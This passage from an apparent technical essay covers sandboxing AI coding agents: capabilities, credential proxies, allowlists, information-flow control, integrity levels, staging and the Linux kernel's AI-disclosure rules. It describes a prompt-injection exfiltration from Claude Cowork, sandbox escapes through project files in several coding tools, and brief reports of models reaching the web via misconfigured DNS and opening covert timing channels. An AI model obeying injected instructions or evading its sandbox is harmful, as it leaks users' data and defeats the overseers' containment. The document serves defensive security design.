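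Weng cites a common description of the danger as a "lethal trifecta" of private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. An attacker who injects an instruction usually needs all three to steal data. An agent that converts the invoices has all three, because the invoices are private, strangers wrote them, and the exchange rates come from a website. The user can't remove any of the three, but can give the agent much less of each than the account provides.

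### Starting with nothing

In a capability system, a new program begins with no access to any resources. Whoever starts the program gives it references to particular resources, and each reference is a capability in Hardy's sense.

Unix already has something similar in file descriptors. When a program opens a file, the kernel checks the permissions and returns a file descriptor, a small number that marks a position in a table the kernel keeps for that process. The program uses the number for later reads and writes. It can't gain access by making up a number, because the table has no entry for it. The program can also pass an open descriptor to another program, which can then use the file even if its own account couldn't have opened it. But an ordinary Unix program also keeps its ambient authority, so it can still open other files by name if its account has permission.

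Robert Watson and colleagues designed a way to switch off that ambient authority in their 2010 paper *Capsicum*, and FreeBSD later adopted it. A launcher can use Capsicum to confine a program as follows:

1. The launcher opens the files and folders that the program needs.
2. It restricts each descriptor to certain operations, such as reading.
3. It puts the process into capability mode. The kernel then refuses system calls that rely on names shared by the whole machine, such as full file paths, the process numbers of other programs and new network addresses.
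4. The program runs with the descriptors it has. If one of them refers to a folder, the program can open files inside that folder but can't climb out of it.

A process can't leave capability mode, and any process it starts is in the same mode.

The main drawback is compatibility, since most existing programs open files by name. Watson and colleagues had to change the source code of the programs they adapted, including the Chromium browser. Python also loads its packages from disk while it runs, so the launcher would have to give the script access to the folders that hold them. A new script is easier to make compatible, because the user can ask the model to write it to use files that are already open. If the script still tries to open a file by its full path, the kernel blocks the attempt, so the protection doesn't depend on the model following the instruction.

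### The confused deputy again

In Hardy's story, the compiler used its own permission to write to a billing file that a user had named. In a capability system, the user would have to pass the compiler an open reference to the output file. The user had no permission to write to the billing file, so they couldn't have obtained a reference to it. The compiler would hold a separate reference for its usage statistics, and would have to choose between the two each time it wrote something.

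Capabilities prevent an outsider from borrowing a deputy's authority merely by naming a file, but they work less well if the deputy is a language model, because it can be misled into combining references it already has. For example, an agent may properly hold references to both the invoice folder and the user's email account. An injected instruction could then lead it to email the invoices to a stranger using only those references. An agent that receives only the references for its current task has fewer harmful combinations available.

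### Choosing a file as permission

The file-picker pattern treats the user's choice of a file as permission to use it, which spares users from writing a list of permissions before opening a document. At the program's request, the operating system shows its usual window for choosing a file. The window belongs to a trusted process outside the sandbox, which has access to all the user's files. When the user chooses one, the trusted process passes the program a reference to that file, and the program receives no information about the others. Sandboxed macOS apps get access to documents this way, as do web pages when a user uploads a photograph.

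The user has to choose a file anyway, so the pattern adds no questions and causes little approval fatigue. A program could draw a fake window, but clicking on a file there wouldn't open it, because only the trusted process can give the program a reference to the file.

The pattern suits tasks that need a few files. A coding agent may need hundreds, so the user chooses a folder, as in Claude Cowork, and grants access to everything in it. Someone who chooses their whole home folder for convenience loses most of the benefit. For a script that runs every month, the system must also remember the choice, since nobody may be there to make it again.

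### Three grants for the invoice script

Combining these ideas, a launcher could run the invoice script like this:

1. The user chooses the invoice folder, and the launcher opens it for reading only.
2. The user chooses the spreadsheet, and the launcher opens that one file for writing.
3. The launcher starts a proxy that contacts only the exchange-rate site, and gives the script an open connection to the proxy.
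4. The launcher puts the script into capability mode and runs it.

The script can no longer reach the user's login keys, photographs or other programs, though it could still cause several harms. It has less access than under the Codex profile, which made a whole folder writable so that programs could save through a temporary file. The script must instead overwrite the spreadsheet in place, and a crash halfway through could ruin the file.

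| Remaining harm | Why the script can still cause it | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong totals | The calculation happens inside the script | Checking a few invoices by hand |
| A spoiled spreadsheet | The script has to write to it | Saving a copy before each run |
| Invoice details sent to the exchange-rate site | The script can read the invoices and contact the site | Restricting the requests, or downloading the rates first |
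| A slow or frozen computer | References don't limit memory or processor time | A separate resource limit |

The user can make the leak to the exchange-rate site very small by having the proxy accept only a currency and a date from the script and build the request itself. With 32 currencies and 365 dates, there are 11,680 possible requests, so each one can carry at most log₂(11,680), or about 13.5 bits of information. A customer's name of 20 letters, stored at the usual 8 bits per letter, takes 160 bits and would need at least 12 requests. The timing of the requests could carry a little more. Lampson suggested this kind of limit for covert channels. The leaked information would reach only the people who run the site or can read its records.

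If the launcher downloads a file of the whole year's rates first, the script can run with no network connection and can't leak data through network requests. This works because the list of currencies and dates doesn't depend on anything secret. A script that had to look up each customer's address online would have to reveal the customers to the lookup service.

### Keeping secrets outside the sandbox

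A leaked password can do more damage than most leaked documents, because whoever copies it can use it from another computer long after the sandbox has gone. The safest place for it is therefore outside. Suppose the exchange-rate site charges for access and recognises its customers by a secret key. The script could work without ever holding the key:

1. The script sends the proxy a request with no key in it.
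2. The proxy, which runs outside the sandbox, checks that the request is for the exchange-rate site.
3. The proxy adds the key and forwards the request over an encrypted connection.
4. The site answers, and the proxy passes the exchange rate back to the script.

Commercial sandboxes offer this arrangement. According to E2B's *Internet access* page, its proxy replaces a reference to a stored secret with the real value only when it forwards a matching request. The user must also set up a separate permission for traffic to the site. IT Brief New Zealand reports that Vercel's firewall can also add credentials on the host, outside the microVM. Vercel assumes that the code may have taken control of the whole guest, including its kernel.

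A proxy stops the script from stealing the key but not from misusing it. If the key also allows purchases of a more expensive subscription, the script can ask the site for one, and the proxy will add the key to that request too. This makes the proxy a confused deputy. It should accept only the kind of request the task needs, or the user should get a key that can only look up rates. Anthropic makes the same argument about databases, that companies can use an agent with read-only access much more widely than one that can change live data.

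Some secrets have to enter the sandbox because the agent inside must be signed in to a service. With KVM-Agent, the user signs in on a trusted device, and the guest receives only a token, a temporary credential used in place of the password. Passwords, passkeys and account-recovery secrets stay outside. But *Coding Agents in KVM* warns that an attacker with root in the guest can steal and use any token there. It therefore recommends narrowly scoped, short-lived tokens, such as a GitHub token that expires and covers only the project's repositories.

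A token's narrow scope limits what a thief can damage, and its short lifetime limits how long the thief can use it. But a thief who can change one repository for an hour may need only a minute to insert a backdoor, which remains after the token expires. A short lifetime also gives little protection if the guest holds a refresh token, which lets its holder obtain new tokens without the password.

Deleting a virtual machine after an attack doesn't cancel any tokens the attacker copied from it. The user has to revoke them with each service, from a device the attacker doesn't control. Cowork makes this easier by giving each session its own token with reduced permissions. Revoking that token doesn't affect the user's own login, which stays in the host's password store.

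The risk table for KVM-Agent also covers money, since a runaway agent can use a lot of paid computing. A cap enforced by the provider stops the spending, unless the credentials in the guest can raise the cap. An alert only tells the user about the bill. The table's advice on destroyed data is similar. Separate guests limit how much an agent can ruin, but each guest still needs backups stored where the agent can't delete them.

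### How files left Claude Cowork

Cowork's first defence against data theft was an allowlist, a list of websites that code in the virtual machine could contact. The list had to include api.anthropic.com, the address of Anthropic's own service, because Cowork can't work without it. An outside researcher showed that this one entry was enough to let files out:

1. A malicious file got into the folder that the user had shared with Cowork. It contained hidden instructions and an access key for the attacker's own Anthropic account.
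2. Claude read the file and followed the instructions, which told it to read other files in the folder.
3. Claude used the attacker's key to upload those files through Anthropic's file-storage service.
4. The proxy checked the destination, found it on the list and let the upload through.
5. The files arrived in the attacker's account.

The virtual machine worked correctly, and so did the allowlist in the narrow sense that no data went to an unlisted address. Keeping the user's credentials outside the virtual machine made no difference, because the attack used a credential the attacker had supplied. Anthropic notes that once hidden text has led an agent to send data out, the log contains only a successful, authorised request, so attacks of this kind are also hard to spot afterwards.

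Anthropic now describes each entry in the allowlist as a "capability grant", having previously thought of the list as a filter on destinations. Allowing a website grants every function that anyone can reach through it. Allowing api.anthropic.com, for example, had also allowed file uploads to any Anthropic account. The same is true of a code-sharing site or a cloud storage service, where any customer can open an account and receive files. An exchange-rate site with no accounts or uploads grants much less. A grant can also grow after the user approves it, because the owner of the website or remote tool can add functions.

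Anthropic fixed the flaw with another proxy, which allows requests to Anthropic's service only if they carry that virtual machine's session token, so the attacker's key no longer works. The proxy also removes a second route by blocking requests that would make Anthropic's servers fetch material from elsewhere. It runs inside the virtual machine because Anthropic's servers can't distinguish Cowork's requests from those of any other customer. A program that gained root there might therefore be able to interfere with the proxy.

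### Filtering by website

At the start of a secure connection, a program normally sends the name of the website unencrypted, so a firewall can check it against a list of allowed sites. Vercel uses this method and blocks connections to other sites before the program has sent them any data. The rest of the traffic is encrypted, so the firewall can detect that a program is contacting a storage service, but not whose account the files are going to. Checking the account would require a proxy that decrypts the traffic, as Anthropic's does. Such a proxy has access to every secret that passes through it, so it becomes part of the trusted computing base.

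A flaw made public in October 2026 contradicts Vercel's statement, also made about its allowlist, that code behind the list cannot send data anywhere the list doesn't permit. Smalley (2026), in *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape*, reports that the security start-up AIR found a way to make an approved server pass data to an unapproved one. The approved server did this as a side effect of checking a digital certificate, and the sandbox never contacted the attacker's server itself. AIR said that Vercel didn't yet know how to fix the flaw and needed time to work it out. AIR had seen no sign that anyone had used the flaw but couldn't rule it out.

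The two cases have different technical causes, but in both the data left through a server that the sandbox was supposed to contact. A shorter allowlist leaves fewer servers that could forward data this way. But Vercel's sandboxes have unrestricted internet access by default, so a user who never writes an allowlist doesn't get even this imperfect protection.

The user can also change the list during a task. Code often needs package registries during setup and no websites afterwards. Cloudflare (2026) lets developers change the network rules of a running sandbox, for example to allow certain sites during setup and then block all web traffic. Like building a container image in advance, this separates installation from use, but it does so within a single sandbox. The launcher must copy the invoices in only after it has blocked web traffic.

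### Replacing the live internet with a copy

In October 2026, OpenAI cut its most advanced models off from the live internet during training. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes "offline environments" for training and evaluating them. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI cuts live internet from all frontier model training* that the models now use a stored copy of the web. The change doesn't apply to the products that customers use.

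*OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* (Kitson, 2026) says the immediate cause of the change was an incident on 20 September, when a model reached the web through a misconfigured DNS server. DNS is the service that turns website names into network addresses. It also carries messages out of a sandbox, which is easy to forget because almost every program needs it.

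With a stored copy, a model can read a page without sending a request to a stranger's server. Like exchange rates downloaded in advance, the copy goes out of date, and a model can't use it to do anything on a real website. Using stored copies also doesn't isolate the model completely. OpenAI says that some of its monitoring and testing still needs outside connections, and in its own tests some models opened a covert channel between isolated machines by manipulating hardware timing.

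Kitson adds that Anthropic has made a similar change for its internal evaluations. The equivalent for someone using a coding agent at home would be a folder of downloaded documentation and packages. This works well for an established programming language but badly for a task that depends on today's news.

### Labels that follow the data

Limits on files and websites apply equally to all the data inside a sandbox, but a user may want an agent to send some of it to a certain person and none of it to anyone else. Information-flow control enforces such rules by labeling data and checking the labels before the data is used.

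A label can record who may receive a value and whether its source is trusted. When a program computes a new value z from x and y, the new label follows from the old ones:

- readers(z) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y), so only people who may see both inputs may see the result
- z is trusted only if both x and y are trusted.

Suppose an invoice amount is labelled as readable only by the user, and an exchange rate as readable by anyone. The converted total is calculated from the invoice amount, so it is also readable only by the user, and the system won't send it to a website. The system checks only the labels, so it doesn't need to recognise an attack.

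CaMeL and FIDES, both from 2025, apply this idea to agents. Weng describes CaMeL as information-flow control that starts from the user's trusted request. Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues, who introduced it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, divide the work between two models. If a user asks for a reminder to every customer with an unpaid invoice, CaMeL proceeds roughly as follows:

1. A planning model sees the request but none of the invoices. It writes a short program that goes through the invoices, extracts the address and amount from each unpaid one, and sends a reminder.
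2. A special interpreter runs the program. When it needs a fact from an invoice, it asks a second model, which reads the text but has no tools.
3. The interpreter labels the answer with its source and carries the label through every later calculation.
4. Before it sends a message, the interpreter checks the labels of the address and the text against a policy.

A hidden instruction in an invoice can't add a step to the program, because the planning model finishes writing it before any model reads the invoice. The instruction can still make the second model, which reads the invoice, return a false address. That address carries a label showing that it came from the invoice and not from the user's contacts, so a policy can block a message to it or ask the user to confirm.

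Manuel Costa, Boris Köpf and colleagues introduced FIDES in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*. It lets the planning model keep making decisions as it works, but hides untrusted text from the planner by storing it in a variable. The planner can pass that variable to a tool without reading the contents. If the planner needs information about the text, a separate model can answer in a restricted form, such as yes or no. An attacker may be able to choose the answer, but one bit cannot hold an instruction. Weng calls such restrictions "capacity bounds".

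Both designs give up some usefulness for this protection. Both were tested on AgentDojo, a benchmark that measures how many tasks an agent completes and how often injected instructions take control of it. CaMeL completed fewer tasks than the same models did without protection. Some tasks don't suit a plan made in advance. If a user says "do what the email from my accountant asks", the agent can't know the steps until it has read the email, and the design forbids it to obey the email. FIDES can complete some tasks that a simpler label-tracking agent would have to refuse, because hiding untrusted text from the planner keeps the planner's decisions trusted.

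Labels are harder to use for coding agents than for office assistants. A single build command may mix the user's code with dozens of downloaded packages, and no interpreter tracks each value through the compiler. The system must either label the whole result as untrusted, which soon leaves the agent with almost nothing it may use without asking, or lose the label. Weng's prototype for checking approval prompts has this problem. It marks files that came from the network and warns the user if the agent later tries to run one, but it trusts common build tools as a whole, including whatever packages they download.

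### Can users write the rules?

Every design in this section needs somebody to decide what the code may do. A sceptic can object that ordinary users will write bad rules, and that strictly enforcing bad rules achieves little. Many users don't know where their login keys are stored or which websites a program contacts. Kamp and Watson expected even professional administrators to leave everything open if the controls were too complicated, and the professional testers in Anthropic's study approved most of the dangerous commands they saw.

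The file picker answers part of this objection, because users grant permission by choosing a file, which they were doing anyway. It doesn't help them choose websites or labels, but companies can have a specialist set those for everyone. Anthropic lets administrators do something similar for folders, by listing the ones that Cowork may open on employees' computers. A person working alone depends on the product's defaults, so unrestricted internet access is a poor default.

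A model could also draft the rules from the user's request before reading any untrusted content, as CaMeL's planner does when it writes its program. For the invoice script, the user would then review three lines (read this folder, write this file, contact this website) instead of 60 lines of code. The draft might grant too much access, and a hurried user might accept it. But the rules have no effect until someone accepts them, and if they allow too little, the script stops with an error.

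These answers are more convincing for a script that the user keeps, because one careful decision lasts for years. With a coding agent, requiring approval for each new file or website brings back approval fatigue. It is easier for the user to decide at the start what never to put in the sandbox, such as account passwords, unrelated projects and files with no backup, and let the agent use the rest.

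## What happens when the code leaves the sandbox?

Limits on files, credentials and websites apply only while code runs inside the sandbox. But the code is a file, and people usually want to use it somewhere else. An editor may load it, a build tool may compile it, a colleague may run it on another laptop, or a server may run it every night. Each does this with its own authority, which the agent's sandbox doesn't restrict.

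### Files that other tools act on

Code written in a sandbox can take effect outside it even if the user never decides to run the file. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) reports seven flaws that Pillar Security found in four coding products: Cursor, Codex, and Google's Gemini CLI and Antigravity. In most cases the agent followed its sandbox's rules. It wrote a file in the project folder, which it was allowed to do, and a trusted program outside the sandbox later acted on that file with the user's authority.

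Software projects contain many files that look like settings but tell other programs which commands to run. *The Agent Stayed in the Sandbox. The Command Still Ran* (Miner, 2026) lists the versions that fixed the flaws. The table draws on both accounts.

| Kind of file | Ordinary purpose | What acted on it outside the sandbox | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hook settings | Running a command at a set point in an agent's work | Cursor's hook system | Fixed in Cursor 3.0.0 |
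| Git settings and hooks | Customising version control | Cursor's Git extension, and Git commands in Codex | Fixed in Cursor 3.0.0 and Codex 0.95.0 |
| Python environment | Holding the copy of Python that a project uses | Cursor's Python extension | Fixed in Cursor 3.1.2 |
| Editor tasks | Building or testing a project automatically | Antigravity's task runner | Google downgraded the report, and Pillar lists no fix |

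The other two flaws didn't depend on a project file. Some agents could send commands to Docker's daemon, and Antigravity's macOS sandbox blocked only what its developers had listed. Cursor fixed its Docker flaw, while OpenAI classed the report as informational and the Gemini CLI team pointed to its documentation. The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them* counts three vendors that released patches, but Miner lists fixes only for Cursor and Codex.

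Google rated both Antigravity flaws as difficult to exploit because the user would have to trust a malicious project or fall for a trick. That makes an attack less likely, but the malicious instructions could be in a project's introduction or a copied setup guide, which agents routinely read. Pillar sells a product that watches for such handovers, so it has a commercial interest in the problem, but the fixes for Cursor and Codex suggest that their developers took the flaws seriously.

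### Protecting settings files

Claude Code and Codex stop sandboxed commands from changing Git's hooks and some of the tools' own settings, but this protects only the files that somebody thought to include. Cursor protected Git's usual settings folder but not a Git folder with a different name. It also accepted hook settings written for another company's product. As Miner observes, tools keep adopting each other's conventions, so more and more files can start a command, and nobody is responsible for the full list.

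Build files are harder to protect because agents often have a good reason to edit them. *The Compiler May Read It, the Agent May Not* (2026) considers a project where the compiler may read certain files but the agent may not. If the agent can edit the build instructions, it can make the build print a protected file. The build instructions therefore have to be trusted too, so someone other than the agent must control them.

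Cohen and colleagues recommend asking the user before an agent creates or changes a file that can trigger automation. They also recommend running helper programs under the same policy as the agent where possible. The second measure seems more dependable because it limits what a helper can do even if nobody knew the file could start it.

### Biba's integrity rules

These flaws break a principle that Kenneth Biba set out for the US Air Force in MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977): data from a less trusted source must not influence a more trusted program. Biba gave every program and file an integrity level. If i(x) is the level of x, the strict version has three rules:

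- Program s may read file f only if i(s) ≤ i(f).
- Program s may change file f only if i(f) ≤ i(s).
- Program s may call program t only if i(t) ≤ i(s).

Running a file counts as reading it, because the computer has to read the instructions to follow them. Suppose a program s reads file a and then writes to file b. The first two rules give i(b) ≤ i(s) ≤ i(a), so b can't have a higher level than a. The same holds for a chain of any length, so no series of programs can carry data from a low file into a higher one.

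If a coding agent and its files had been at level 1 and the user's own tools at level 2, these rules would have blocked the flaws in the table, because the tools couldn't have read the agent's files. The third rule would have kept the agent away from Docker's daemon. But the rules protect only against tampering. A level 1 program may read level 2 files, so keeping secrets requires separate limits.

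The strict rules have a serious practical drawback, because the user couldn't open the invoice script in their normal editor, even to check it. Biba admitted that the rules put many files out of a program's reach, and described two alternatives. Under the low-water mark policy, a program may read any file, but its level then falls to min(i(s), i(f)). After opening the invoice script, an editor couldn't save the user's other documents until the user restarted it. MITRE's text calls this "rather disagreeable behavior". Under the ring policy, a program may read anything and keep its level, but has to check the data itself.

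FreeBSD's *mac_biba* enforces the strict rules for reading and writing, and a related module called LOMAC enforces the low-water mark. The integrity levels in Windows are closer to the ring policy. Microsoft's *What is the Windows Integrity Mechanism?* explains that they don't stop a higher-integrity program from reading or running a lower-integrity file. Microsoft feared that rigid barriers would break sharing between applications, such as copy and paste. It also rejected the low-water mark, because a program might already have important files open when its level fell. These choices keep existing software working, but they let a trusted tool act on an untrusted file.

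Windows can attach a restriction to a program file. According to Microsoft's *Mandatory Integrity Control*, a program starts at a low integrity level if its file has that level. This doesn't help with the invoice script, because Windows starts Python, and the script is only a file that Python reads.

*Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* warns that information-flow labels can get lost when a model rewrites what it reads. Integrity levels for an agent's files would have the same weakness.

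### Marks on downloaded files

Windows and macOS use a simpler method, marking files from the internet and checking them when someone opens them. The Windows mark, called the Mark of the Web, is hidden data that browsers and email programs store with a file to record its origin (Stevens, 2025). When a user opens a marked program from the Windows desktop, Windows checks its reputation and digital signature and asks for confirmation. Office opens marked documents in a restricted view and blocks any macros (small programs) inside them.

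Eric Lawrence, who writes the blog text/plain (2016), calls the mark "valuable, but fragile" and lists many ways to lose it:

- The program that downloads a file has to add the mark, and command-line tools such as curl don't.
- USB drives with the older FAT32 format can't store it.
- Some archive tools don't copy it to the files they extract.
- The user can remove it by ticking a box, and Windows 11 removes it from a program after the first reputation check.

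Even if the mark survives, Windows doesn't check it when someone starts the program from a command line. Microsoft's *Macros from the internet are blocked by default in Office* says that files downloaded by OneDrive's sync program have no mark.

On macOS, browsers and many other apps put a quarantine mark on downloads. Apple's *Review Gatekeeper security technology and runtime protection* explains that when a user first opens downloaded software, macOS checks that it comes from an identified developer, that Apple has scanned it for known malicious content, and that nobody has altered it, then asks the user to approve it. WWDC Notes' *Advances in macOS Security* says that the mark can also be missing here, usually from updates an app downloads for itself, unless the app is sandboxed. But macOS depends less on the mark than Windows does, because since 2019 it has checked all software at first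 launch and scanned it for malicious content at every launch. When a user runs a Python script from the command line, the software that macOS launches is again Python, not the script.

These marks record how a file arrived, not who wrote it. According to Microsoft, the Windows scripting tool PowerShell by default requires a trusted signature on downloaded scripts unless the user has unblocked them, but not on scripts written on the same computer. PowerShell may therefore refuse to run a script that a user downloads from a chatbot's website, but it runs the same script without requiring a signature if a coding agent writes it straight to the disk.

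### Working on a copy

It is more reliable to keep the agent's files apart from the user's until somebody accepts them, which engineers call staging. The file system by Zhong and colleagues, which holds back an agent's changes, is one example. With an ordinary sandbox, staging can work like this:

1. A program outside the sandbox copies the project and gives the agent the copy.
2. The agent edits the copy and runs its tests there.
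3. The outside program compares the copy with the original and shows the user the differences, usually as lists of added and removed lines.
4. The user accepts or rejects each change.
5. The outside program applies the accepted changes to the real folder.

Checks for tampering have to run outside the sandbox. *Avalon-M1* (2026), which trains groups of agents that share root access in a gVisor sandbox, explains that an agent could replace the tools that list or inspect files. Checking the tools' digests inside the sandbox wouldn't help, because the agent could also tamper with the program that calculates them. An outside server therefore compares the tools and test inputs with a record made during setup.

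The comparison should also cover every file. Developers often set Git to ignore their Python environments, so an ordinary Git comparison would leave out the kind of file behind one of the Cursor flaws. Viewing the changes in a program that only displays text is safest, because opening the copy in a full editor could start the automation the user is trying to check.

KVM-Agent quarantines retrieved files so the user can inspect them before other tools act on them, but quarantine doesn't make the files safe. *Coding Agents in KVM* warns that exported code, clipboard contents and even text printed in the terminal still need scrutiny.

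Staging covers only changes to files, so it can't hold back an email or a payment. Steinder and Franke note that no existing operating system separates reversible from irreversible actions or requires extra authorisation for irreversible ones. The sandbox therefore has to block irreversible actions separately while the agent works on the copy.

### What should raise code from untrusted to trusted?

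*PerMIT* (2026), a design for protecting agents' long-term memory, does not let anyone change a memory entry once it exists. The system can make a trusted copy of an untrusted entry, but only after it shows the user the entry's exact contents and the user accepts them. The original stays untrusted. Before untrusted text can reach a tool, the user must also accept it for that specific tool.

The same rule would suit programs. Acceptance would apply to one exact version and one use, and any later edit would produce a new, untrusted file. A user can still accept code without understanding it, so the decision needs evidence. Review and tests can find faults but can't rule out others. Tests are stronger evidence if the agent can't prepare for them, and *Avalon-M1* keeps its hidden tests outside the sandbox until grading.

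A period of limited use also provides some evidence of safety, but it can be weak. Suppose the invoice script runs once a month for a year without causing harm. If every run had the same independent chance p of causing harm, the chance of 12 clean runs would be (1 − p)¹², or about 7% when p is 20%. A clean year therefore can't confidently rule out a script that causes harm in one run out of five. The calculation also doesn't account for a fault that occurs only on a particular date. The sandbox's log may be more informative, since it can show whether the script ever tried to exceed its limits. If it never did, the limits fit the task and the user has no reason to remove them.

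The agent should never decide whether its own code leaves the sandbox. Biba distinguished mandatory rules, which an outside authority sets, from discretionary ones, which users can change. Office applies both kinds to macros. A user can unblock a single file, but a company can override that choice, select the publishers it trusts and stop employees from adding others. But trusting a publisher allows every macro signed with the same certificate, and trusting a folder allows the macros in every file saved there. An agent that could write to a trusted folder could therefore make its own files trusted.

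On a personal computer, the decision to let code leave the sandbox belongs to the owner of the files at risk. On a company's server, it belongs to whoever is responsible for the data there, who may not be the person who asked for the code. For shared projects, *Coding Agents in KVM* suggests human review and branch protection, a GitHub setting that can block unreviewed changes to a project's main version.

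### The invoice script becomes a monthly job

Suppose an agent writes the invoice script in a copy of the project, using three made-up invoices. A comparison with the original project shows two new files: the script and an editor settings file the user didn't ask for. The user accepts the script and rejects the settings file. A program outside the sandbox then copies the script to a folder that agents can't change and records its digest.

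For the first real run, the launcher gives the script only the three permissions its task needs, and the user checks several totals by hand. The spreadsheet comes from untrusted code but lacks the download mark that would make Office block its macros. Saving it as .xlsx avoids this problem because that format can't store macros. The script should also save any wording from the invoices as plain text, in case one of them contains a malicious formula.

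A scheduler normally starts a job with the full authority of the user's account, so a script can easily lose its sandbox when it is scheduled. The scheduled command should therefore start the launcher, which checks the digest, applies the limits and then runs the script. Nobody will be there to answer a prompt, so a request outside the limits should fail and leave an error message. The agent must not be able to edit the schedule, the launcher or the list of limits.

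The exchange-rate site may change its format and break the script. If an agent repairs it, the repaired version has a different digest and starts as untrusted, however well the old one worked. The user would have to accept the new version and check its first totals, as they did with the old one. If the user emails the script to a colleague, the colleague's computer may mark the attachment, but running it from the command line triggers no check, and the script runs without limits unless the colleague also sets up a sandbox.

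## How can a system record that a model wrote the code, and what does the record prove?

A colleague who receives the invoice script by email can't tell from the file that a model wrote it. The text is ordinary Python, and a download mark, if the file still has one, records only how the file arrived. Provenance is a record of who or what made a piece of code, from which inputs and by which steps. People can use it to answer four separate questions.

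| Question | Answer for the invoice script | Usual kind of record |
|---|---|---|
| Who submitted it? | Alice, who sent it and vouches for it | A sign-off line or a signature |
| What produced it? | A coding agent using a particular model | A tag that Alice adds herself |
| From which inputs? | Alice's request, three sample invoices and two packages | A build attestation for the packages, and usually nothing for the request |
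| Has it changed since? | No, if its digest is still the same | A digest protected by a signature |

A computer can quickly check a digest, but it usually has to rely on the author's statement about what produced the code.

### The Linux kernel's rules

Linux kernel developers send their changes, called patches, to public mailing lists. Each patch ends with short lines called tags. Contributors add a Signed-off-by tag to certify the Developer Certificate of Origin, a statement that they have the right to submit the code under the project's licence. The tag is plain text that anyone can type, not a cryptographic signature.

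The Linux kernel project published its first rules for AI tools in 2026. It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026) traces them to a meeting in late 2025, where the kernel's maintainers agreed that a human must be accountable for every patch and that contributors should disclose their tools. *AI Coding Assistants*, in the Linux 7.0 kernel documentation, forbids AI agents to add Signed-off-by tags because only humans can legally certify the Developer Certificate of Origin. The person who submits a patch must review all the generated code, check its licensing and take full responsibility for it. These rules establish who is responsible for a patch but don't ensure that it works.

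The same rules introduced an Assisted-by tag that named the tool and the exact model, as in "Assisted-by: Claude:claude-3-opus". Contributors could add specialised analysis tools to the line but were told to leave out editors and compilers.

Developers had argued about such a tag since the previous summer. In *On the use of LLM assistants for kernel development*, Corbet (2025) reports that one proposal would have used "Generated-by" for all automated tools, and another would have listed the model as a co-developer. Supporters wanted to be able to find every patch a particular tool had helped to write, in case it kept producing the same bug or a court ruled its output infringed copyright. Jakub Kicinski replied that the information mattered only during review, and that keeping it permanently would be free advertising for the tool.

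Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, wanted the documentation to treat AI as "just a tool". Lorenzo Stoakes, another maintainer, had objected that this ignored the risk of a flood of poor AI-generated patches. Torvalds (2026) answered on the mailing list in January that documentation is for good actors, since "the AI slop people aren't going to document their patches as such". If he is right, a tag disclosing AI use can't protect a project from careless or hostile contributors, but it can still help maintainers decide how to review patches from honest ones.

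### How the tag shrank and then disappeared

By July 2026, several maintainers doubted that the tag was useful even for honest contributors. Corbet (2026) found it on 706 changes in a test version of Linux 7.2, about 5% of the total, and complained that people were widely ignoring the rule. Corbet recalled two reasons for naming the model, copyright and model-specific security flaws, but couldn't guess whether either would ever prove useful. Carvalho Chehab (2026) quotes an exchange in which Theodore Tso pointed out that some developers use unreleased models whose names are confidential.

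Corbet then circulated a patch by Christian Brauner that shortened the tag to "Assisted-by: LLM", and a later version of the rules adopted the shorter tag. This removed the advertising, but it meant that nobody could use the tag to trace a fault to one model. Konstantin Ryabitsev suggested adding how the contributor had used the model, for example "[design, codegen, tests]". At least one maintainer was already deleting the tags before accepting patches.

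Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer, defended the tag in a July reply on the mailing list (2026) as a signal to review a patch as generated code, and said that if contributors lied about it, "that's on them". But Hildenbrand (2026) found that the signal helped little, because the author of an untagged patch might still have used a model, and a tag didn't show how the author had used one. Vlastimil Babka, whom Stoakes (2026) quotes, said that nobody could enforce the rule, because a contributor can deny using a model and there is no definite proof. Such a rule penalises people who disclose, so Babka expected them to stop.

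At their summit in Prague on 8 October 2026, maintainers decided to drop the tag, according to Slashdot's *Linux Maintainers Can Now Submit AI-Generated Code Without Declaring It* (2026). Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) reports that about 10% of the 18,533 changes in Linux 7.3 had carried the tag, although developers believed that actual AI use was much higher. Kroah-Hartman now supported the removal. Laurent Pinchart still wanted clear expectations about AI use, even if some people ignored them. Torvalds rejected any rule against using particular tools and sarcastically suggested that the project might as well ban compilers to make developers prove that they understand their programs.

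The current version of *AI Coding Assistants* no longer mentions the tag, but the Linux kernel documentation's *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content* still asks contributors to be open about where their code came from, so Slashdot's headline overstates the change. If a tool wrote a meaningful part of a patch, contributors should name the tool, describe which parts it affected and how they tested the result, and include the prompts or a summary of them. Spelling corrections and automatic renaming don't need to be disclosed. Each maintainer may then treat the patch normally, ask for more testing or reject it.

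The change is mainly in where the information goes. LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026) quotes a report from the summit that the information should move to the cover letter, the message that introduces a set of patches. LPAR objects that it will then be hard to tell whether a serious defect came from a model. The objection has some force, because a tag stays in the code's permanent history, whereas people usually have to find a cover letter in an email archive. But if the developers' suspicions were right, a search for tagged changes would already have missed most of the generated code.

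The kernel project relies more on checking patches than on knowing their origin. *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* (Posch, 2026) describes a system in which several leading models review each patch, to filter out mistakes that any one of them invents. An AI assistant that finds a bug must try to write a program that demonstrates it, supply a tested fix, and list anything it could not test. The assistant may not send the report itself.

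A case from October shows why a good record of origin can't replace such checks. Torvalds used Claude Code to write a change to how the kernel reads files, and disclosed this. Slashdot reports that reviewers then found a race condition, a fault that depends on the order in which parts of a program run. Torvalds is as well known as anyone in the project, and the tool was on record, but reviewers found the fault only by examining the code.

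### Bans and line-by-line records

Some projects refuse generated code. Tsai, in *Zig's Anti-AI Contribution Policy*, quotes the rules of the programming language Zig, which forbid the use of language models in proposed changes, bug reports and comments, including for translation. Under a ban, contributors don't have to decide how much help to disclose, but the ban depends on their honesty as much as a tag does. It also applies only to the project's own code. For example, Bun, a prominent program written in Zig and owned by Anthropic, makes heavy use of AI.

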